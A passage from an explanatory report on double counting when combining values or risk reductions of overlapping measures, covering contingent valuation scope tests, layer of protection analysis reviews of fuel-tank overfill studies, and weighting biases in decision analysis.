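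| Estimate | Whole | Sum of parts | Ratio | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original low estimate | $201 | $610 | 3.0 | Yes |
| Linear model, negative values allowed | $250 | $420 | 1.7 | No |
| Linear model, positive values only | $435 | $1,115 | 2.6 | Yes |
| Logarithmic model, medians | $200 | $360 | 1.8 | No |

He counts the two results without a significant difference as passes. But in every row, the values of the parts add up to at least two-thirds more than the value of the whole. The two differences are not significant only because the margins of error are wide, so these passes don't show that the values add up.

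Two of the twelve mistakes listed in the reply concern these passes. The linear model assumes that some people would pay to prevent the cleanup. Desvousges, Mathews and Train consider this implausible, while Whitehead answers that some respondents may see the cleanup as a wasteful intrusion into private business. The survey had no question about this, so the number who felt that way is unknown.

The other mistake is adding medians. Suppose 60% of people would pay nothing for a good and 40% would pay $100, and the same is true of a second good. Both medians are zero. But if people's values for the two goods are independent, 64% would pay for at least one of them, so the median for the two together is $100. Desvousges, Mathews and Train recalculated the median for the four parts assuming independent values and got $4,904 instead of $359.

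This correction probably goes too far. A person who would pay a lot to clean the river is likely to pay a lot for the lake too. If ranking people by how much they would pay gave the same order for all four parts, the medians could be added and Whitehead's $359 would be right. The true figure must depend on how closely people's values for the different parts are correlated, which cannot be measured when each person values only one part.

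In 2024 Whitehead conceded another of the twelve mistakes. He had declared that the survey passed because two confidence intervals overlapped, but a difference can be significant even when the intervals overlap. He called the error embarrassing, then calculated a wider interval for the value of the whole programme, from $234 to $2,062. The sum of the parts in that model, $1,114, falls inside this interval, so he maintains that the data cannot show a failure. But the interval is so wide that the survey would have avoided failure even if people had ignored scope completely and valued each of the four parts as much as the whole, because the parts would then have added up to about $1,745. The width of the interval is a good reason not to use that model for the test, but it does not show that the survey passed.

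*Shots fired at the end of a debate on contingent valuation* (2025), a post by someone who had worked on a similar study of air pollution, calls the 2020 reply a very effective takedown. But it describes the adding-up test as comparing the value of the package with the sum of the values of each good alone, and substitution between the goods can explain a failure of that version of the test.

Both sides have worked for parties to oil-spill cases. Whitehead says that BP funded Desvousges, Mathews and Train to discredit contingent valuation after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill. In *Review of Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods* (2024), he also says that BP funded the 2017 book that reprinted their test. He reports that he consulted for the State of Florida on damage from the same spill. The 2020 reply declares no competing interests. A reader has reason to be wary of how each side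 chose its methods, but can check most of the arguments above without trusting either side.

People in this survey responded much too weakly to the size of the programme, and neither substitution nor income is likely to explain that. The exact ratio is uncertain, and one small online sample cannot show how larger and more careful surveys would perform.

### When the good is safety

The standard is stricter for safety surveys than for surveys about lakes. For small risks of death, WTP should in theory be nearly proportional to the risk reduction, so the scope elasticity should be close to 1. Suppose the elasticity were 0.2 instead, and people would pay $100 to reduce their risk by 1 in 100,000, which implies a value of $10 million per statistical life. They would then pay only about $115 for a reduction of 2 in 100,000, which implies about $5.7 million, so the estimate would depend heavily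 on the size of the reduction in the survey question.

Beattie and colleagues (1998) asked people in Britain to value improvements in road safety, and many gave the same or nearly the same answer for a larger reduction in risk as for a smaller one contained in it. This gave the researchers serious doubts about using standard contingent valuation to put a money value on safety. Substitution does little to justify such answers when the risks are this small. People may instead have trouble telling two tiny probabilities apart, or may be answering as if asked whether safer roads are a good thing.

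The air pollution study, *Investigating the Characteristics of Stated Preferences* (Bateman, Cameron and Tsoumas, 2006), gives a less clear result. Participants valued a scheme to protect human health from vehicle emissions, a scheme to protect plants from power station emissions, and both together. Their values showed some sensitivity to scope, but the values of the two separate schemes added up to substantially more than the value of the combined scheme.

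The health and plant schemes prevent different harm, so there is no physical overlap to subtract. People might still regard them as substitutes, for example if each satisfies the same wish to do something about pollution. Respondents valued each scheme as an alternative to the others, without being told that one was already in place, so the separate values need not add up in theory. Bateman, Cameron and Tsoumas acknowledge that they cannot distinguish substitution from a real inconsistency. Another group valuing the plant scheme with the health scheme already in place would have helped to distinguish them.

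The experiment also varied when respondents learned how many schemes they would value. Some heard at the start, while others learned of each scheme only when they reached it. The effect on their answers depended on the order of the schemes. In an earlier study of a lake in Norfolk, people gave higher values when they began with the smallest improvement and did not yet know about the larger ones. A survey about several safety measures should therefore describe the whole list before asking for any values, or at least use the same procedure for every measure it compares.

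Bishop cites a survey by Shiell and Gold (2002) in which the value people placed on a vaccination depended on whether they valued it alone or within a larger set, even when it protected only the buyer. Moral satisfaction is unlikely to explain this effect when nobody else benefits.

The simplest example of people valuing a part more than the whole involves flight insurance. Johnson and colleagues (1993) asked some people what they would pay for a policy covering death from terrorism, and others what they would pay for one covering death from any cause. On average, people offered more for the terrorism policy. The policies are nested, since the any-cause policy pays out whenever the terrorism policy does and in many other cases. The any-cause policy therefore cannot be worth less to anyone who wants the money to go to their family.

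Unlike "any cause," the word "terrorism" probably brings a frightening picture to mind. This fits Baron and Greene's finding that people think about the good presented to them. Different people valued the two insurance policies, so nobody could notice the contradiction, and most would probably correct it if they saw both. Insurance pays out after a death rather than preventing one, so the experiment does not directly test how people value safety. It does show that naming one vivid hazard can lead people to value a narrow measure more than a broader one that includes it.

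### What substitution can explain

Theory allows substitutes to be worth less together than separately, but this accounts for only some of the results.

| Result | Can substitution explain it? |
|---|---|
| Health and plant schemes are worth more separately than together | Yes, because people valued each scheme alone |
| Restaurant vouchers are worth more separately than together | Perhaps partly, if a main course makes dessert less appealing |
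| Rescue equipment is worth $123 alone and $14 when reached last | Partly, but people were also dividing an amount they had already given |
| Rescue equipment is worth as much as all environmental services | Only if the other services add nothing |
| Saving 2,000 birds is worth about as much as saving 200,000 | Only if people don't care about the additional birds |
| Four parts of a cleanup are worth three times the whole | Very little, because people heard which improvements were already coming |
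| A larger cut in a small road risk is worth no more than a smaller one | No, because a second small reduction should be worth nearly as much as the first |
| Terrorism cover is worth more than cover for any cause | No, because the broader policy includes the narrower one |

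## How analysts handle overlap in practice

Safety engineers and decision analysts combine measures as part of their job, unlike survey respondents, who have rarely thought about the questions they are asked. Some of the analysts' and engineers' methods include a rule against double counting, but audits and experiments suggest that a rule alone does not prevent it.

### Layer of protection analysis

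Chemical and fuel companies use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide whether a hazard needs another safeguard. The analyst estimates how often an initiating event happens, such as a level gauge failing while a tank is filling. The analyst multiplies this frequency by the probability that each protection layer fails when needed, and by the probabilities of other conditions needed for harm, such as ignition. If the result is above the company's target, the tank needs more protection.

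A layer earns credit only if it is independent of the initiating event and of every other credited layer. Suppose the initiating event happens 0.1 times a year and three layers each fail one time in ten:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 accidents a year

If two of the layers share a sensor, the analyst can credit only one of them:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 accidents a year

The second figure is cautious, because the two layers can still back each other up when the sensor works. If the sensor fails 5% of the time, accounting for half of each layer's failures, both layers fail together about 5.3% of the time and the true frequency is about 0.0005. Crediting both layers understates the risk by a factor of five, while crediting one overstates it by a factor of two. A common-cause formula would be more accurate, but it requires knowing how often the sensor fails, while the LOPA rule requires only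 a list of shared parts.

A factor of ten matters because engineers grade automatic safety systems in steps of ten, called safety integrity levels. A level 1 system fails between one time in ten and one in 100, and a level 2 system between one in 100 and one in 1,000. Wrongly crediting one layer can therefore lower the required level by one.

### Fifteen studies of fuel tanks

In 2005 a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot in England overflowed, and the vapour exploded. Companies with similar tanks later sent LOPA studies to the Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, examined 15 of these studies for the regulator and reviewed seven in detail. They found that many did not show their layers were independent. Layers often shared a level gauge or the programmable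 controller that processes its signal, and the operators who had to respond to alarms often had other tasks.

The review doesn't give the number of studies it counts as "many", but it notes possible dependence or double counting in each of the seven studies.

| Company | What the study may have counted twice |
|---|---|
| A | An operator watching the level, once in the frequency of the initiating event and once as a layer |
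| B | One controller, used by both alarm layers |
| C | One controller, used by the operator's alarm and the automatic shut-off |
| D | One operator, who has to notice a faulty gauge and respond to both alarms |
| E | One operator, who responds to both alarms |
| F | The tank gauge, as an initiating event and as part of the only layer |
| G | The gauge and the operator, as causes of overfilling and as the alarm layer against it |

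At Company E, operators opened the wrong valve about 0.76 times a year while blending petrol. The study assumed that half of these errors would send petrol to a tank without enough room, giving 0.38 potential overfills a year. If each alarm fails one time in ten, two independent alarms would allow one overfill in about 260 years. But Chambers and colleagues concluded that only one alarm should count, because the same operator had to respond to both. With a single alarm, the estimate becomes one overfill in about 26 years.

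Company A divided an initiating event into steps and multiplied their probabilities. A ship would have to carry more kerosene than its documents stated (0.001), an inspector would have to miss this (0.001), and the tank operator would have to miss it too (0.1). With 25 deliveries a year, this would happen once in 400,000 years, before the study credits any protection layer. Chambers and colleagues thought such frequencies too low and doubted that the steps were independent. They also suspected that the study counted the operator's check twice, first as a step in the initiating event and later as a protection layer.

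Some studies counted low staffing more than once. For example, Company A put the chance of someone being in the danger area at 0.1, then put the chance of a fatal injury at 0.1 because few people worked on the site. But the second figure should be the chance that someone already in the danger area dies. If that chance is close to 1, the study understated the risk of death almost tenfold.

Other studies followed the rule at least in part. Company C took no credit for staff watching the level, because the same people had set up the transfer. It did credit them with responding to alarms, reasoning that an alarm gives them a second chance to notice a mistake. Company B called its two layers independent, but its final figure appears to credit only one. These studies also had several problems besides overlap. Chambers and colleagues found Company B's figure still far too low, and their more realistic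 values for ignition and other factors raised it about 21-fold.

The errors may often have made little difference to what companies did. Eleven of the 15 studies recommended a new or replacement protection system built to a safety integrity level, which Chambers and colleagues considered a good position given the problems. Company F's calculations suggested that it needed nothing more, but the reviewers thought a corrected study could show that it needed a system of level 1 or higher. The company later decided to install a level 2 system.

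Chambers and colleagues took the studies at face value and warned that some of their own comments may be wrong because the documents were incomplete. Their findings date from 2009. Later industry guidance, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, has an appendix of more than 40 pages on using LOPA for tank overflow, so current studies may be better.

### Software that subtracts

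Some tools have no rule for overlap. The documentation for PLANTA's project management software gives an example of a risk with a probability of 50% and damage of 10,000. Two measures cost 1,000 each and reduce the risk by 20% and 40%. The software subtracts both figures from 50% as percentage points, which would give −10%, so it sets the probability to zero. It then reports a total of 2,000, which is only the cost of the measures.

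The documentation labels these figures "relative risk reduction", so a user might reasonably enter 20% to mean a fifth of the current risk. The table shows how much the totals depend on how the figures are interpreted and combined. Each total is the expected damage plus the cost of the measures.

| Meaning of 20% and 40% | Rule | Probability left with both | Total with both | Total with the stronger only |
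|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | Subtract | 0% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Percentage points | Multiply | 6% | 2,600 | 2,000 |
| Shares of the present risk | Multiply | 24% | 4,400 | 4,000 |

In the second row, one measure alone would leave a 30% risk and the other a 10% risk. These are 0.6 and 0.2 of the 50% baseline, so the two together leave 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 6%. In the third row, they leave 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 24%.

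If the figures are percentage points, the two measures must overlap, because they cannot remove 60 points from a risk of 50. The remaining probability could be anything from zero to 10%, and it would be 10% if the weaker measure were nested in the stronger. PLANTA's rule therefore assumes the best possible case, in which adding the weaker measure to the stronger one just breaks even. If the effects multiply, adding the weaker measure costs 1,000 and prevents only 400 of expected damage.

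The documentation also notes that users don't see this adjustment on the screen. The software therefore hides impossible totals, which are one of the few obvious signs of double counting. Users who enter overlapping measures will get no warning, though one example can't show how often users do this.

### Splitting a criterion

Even a tool with a better formula depends on the numbers people enter, which depend on how the analyst lays out the problem. Suppose a committee scores two plans on safety and cost, with equal weights. The first plan scores 80 on safety and 40 on cost, and the second scores 50 and 75, so the second wins, 62.5 to 60. An analyst then splits safety into "safety of staff" and "safety of visitors", and the committee gives each of the three criteria a third of the weight. If each plan's original safety score applies to both groups, the first plan now wins, 66.7 to 58.3.

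The weight on safety has risen from a half to two-thirds only because safety now takes up two lines, one for staff and one for visitors. A check for double counting would miss this, because staff and visitors are different people and the new list contains no duplicate.

Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, tested whether splitting an objective into more attributes changes the weight people give it. They used three objectives, described by three, four, five or six attributes. Participants gave significantly more weight to objectives described in more detail. The effect appeared with several methods of asking for weights, though it was somewhat weaker when the researchers inferred the weights from judgments of whole options. The researchers suggested that people give more weight to attributes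 that are spelled out because these come to mind more easily.

Another explanation is that people start with equal weights and then adjust them too little. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007) modeled this in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*. They asked employees of an electric utility to weight environmental and economic attributes in two ways: all at once, and by dividing weight first among broad objectives and then within each. The results fitted the explanation, and the model can estimate what the weights would have been without the bias. The accuracy of that estimate depends on whether the model is right about where people start, and the correction does not address overlap between the effects of two measures.

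Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) warn in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* against inferring individual bias from group averages, which tend towards equal weights. If people answered at random, each of three attributes would get a third of the weight on average. If one attribute were split in two, each of the resulting four would get a quarter, so the split attribute's total weight would rise from a third to a half without anyone being consistently biased. A committee that averaged its members' weights would still give that attribute too much weight.

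### Branches missing from a fault tree

Leaving something off a list can also distort judgment. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people diagrams of reasons a car might not start. The full tree had branches for faults in the battery, starter, ignition and fuel system, for other engine problems, for vandalism, and for "all other problems". People estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each branch. Some groups, including one of experienced mechanics, saw a tree with several branches missing.

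Cars still fail for a given reason after its branch is removed from the diagram. If the missing branches account for 30 failures and "all other problems" for 8, people who see the shorter tree should raise the 8 to 38. But Fischhoff and colleagues found that people were quite insensitive to what was missing. They also found that people considered a branch more important when they saw it split in two, while adding detail had only small effects.

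Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the low estimates of "all other" problems: people might not think of the missing causes, might be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or might not believe the cover story. The first explanation had the broadest support, and uncertainty about the branches also contributed.

None of the 15 fuel-tank LOPA studies described how the analysts had found their initiating events, so Chambers and colleagues could not tell whether any were missing. The car experiments suggest that readers of such a list are unlikely to notice gaps. Dividing a branch in two makes it seem more important, but in LOPA, dividing an initiating event into steps that must all go wrong, as Company A did, makes it seem rarer.

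### Weights in real decisions

Many of the weighting experiments used students and hypothetical choices. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) looked for similar patterns in 230 sets of weights, given by individuals or groups, from 61 real environmental and energy decisions. In most cases, participants first divided the weight among the main objectives, then divided each objective's share among its parts. The study did not directly test the effect of splitting, because nobody had weighted the same objectives both split and unsplit.

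They found a different pattern, which they call asymmetry bias. In 71% of the 103 sets of weights they could use for this comparison, the average weight per part was higher for the objective with the fewest parts than for the one with the most. In about a third of the sets, the difference was roughly what it would be if both objectives had the same total weight.

The two biases have different effects when one objective has two parts and another has five. If all seven parts matter equally, the first objective should get 29% of the weight and the second 71%, so people who start by dividing the weight equally between the objectives give the first too much. If the two objectives matter equally, people who spread the weight evenly over all seven parts give the second too much. Some analysts hide the parts until people have weighted the main objectives. This may reduce splitting bias, but it also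 prevents people from allowing for the number of parts.

The 71% may not all be bias. Analysts might describe an objective in detail because it has many minor aspects, in which case each part should get little weight. Marttunen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the participants' true preferences. They also looked at 20 sets in which the most heavily weighted part did not belong to the most heavily weighted objective. In 17 of these, that part belonged to the objective with the fewest parts. Arithmetic could explain much of this, since a part of a less important objective can get the most weight overall only if it shares that objective's weight with few others.

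They found no sign that people simply give all main objectives equal weight, a bias that *Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015) lists as difficult to correct. The lowest weight averaged 0.15 and the highest 0.43. Jacobi and Hobbs's explanation could still hold, because people who started from equal weights and adjusted too little would also end up with unequal ones.

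Long lists also gave minor objectives a large combined weight. In three cases with 17 to 27 detailed objectives, the five to eight least important ones together had as much weight as the most important one. A plan could therefore make up for failing on the main objective by doing well on several minor ones. Marttunen and colleagues accept that these weights may reflect what participants wanted, but ask whether a shorter list would have served them better.

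### Building a basket of climate measures

People choosing a set of measures may also get different results depending on where they start. *Creating a strategy portfolio for climate change mitigation*, by Lahtinen and Hämäläinen, describes a web experiment in which each participant chose eight of 15 emission-reduction strategies twice, once by adding them to an empty basket and once by removing them from a full one. The researchers counted how many strategies appeared in both of a participant's final baskets, and recorded how long each procedure took, how difficult participants found it and which result they preferred.

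A score of eight means the procedure made no difference to the choice. Two baskets filled at random would share 4.3 strategies on average. Lahtinen and Hämäläinen suspected that people might consider each strategy in isolation, commit too early to the first ones they thought of, or find it harder to remove a strategy than to leave it out.

Climate strategies often overlap. For example, saving electricity reduces emissions less once power stations burn less coal. The similarity score doesn't measure whether people allow for this. In the four-measure example, two operators that each choose two measures can both be perfectly consistent, though only one handles the overlap correctly. The operator that ignores overlap ends up with A and B, whether it adds the two measures with the highest stand-alone effects or removes the two with the lowest. The operator that recalculates at every step ends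 up with the better pair, A and D, whether it adds A and then D or removes C and then B.

### Would training or software help?

Chambers and colleagues recommended better training, procedures and data for LOPA. Neither they nor the experiments on weights, fault trees and climate strategies tested whether these changes would reduce double counting. Lahtinen and Hämäläinen describe behavioural research on environmental portfolios as very limited.

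The closest evidence is about weights, and it is mixed. According to the literature review by Marttunen and colleagues, people gave too much weight to objectives that had been split into parts, even when researchers had told them not to. Teaching worked better for a different mistake, failing to adjust a criterion's weight when the difference between its best and worst outcomes changes.

Software could ask the analyst to name the sensor, controller, operator and valve in each layer, and flag any that appear twice. This would have caught the shared parts at companies B, C and E, but not Company A's double use of low staffing, which was part of an argument rather than a piece of equipment.

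Researchers could test both remedies by asking analysts to estimate the joint risk reduction at an invented plant, where the researchers already know the right answer. Some analysts would get training, some would get the software, and some would get neither. The plant should include independent safeguards as well as overlapping ones, because analysts who become too suspicious of overlap may stop crediting safeguards that add protection.
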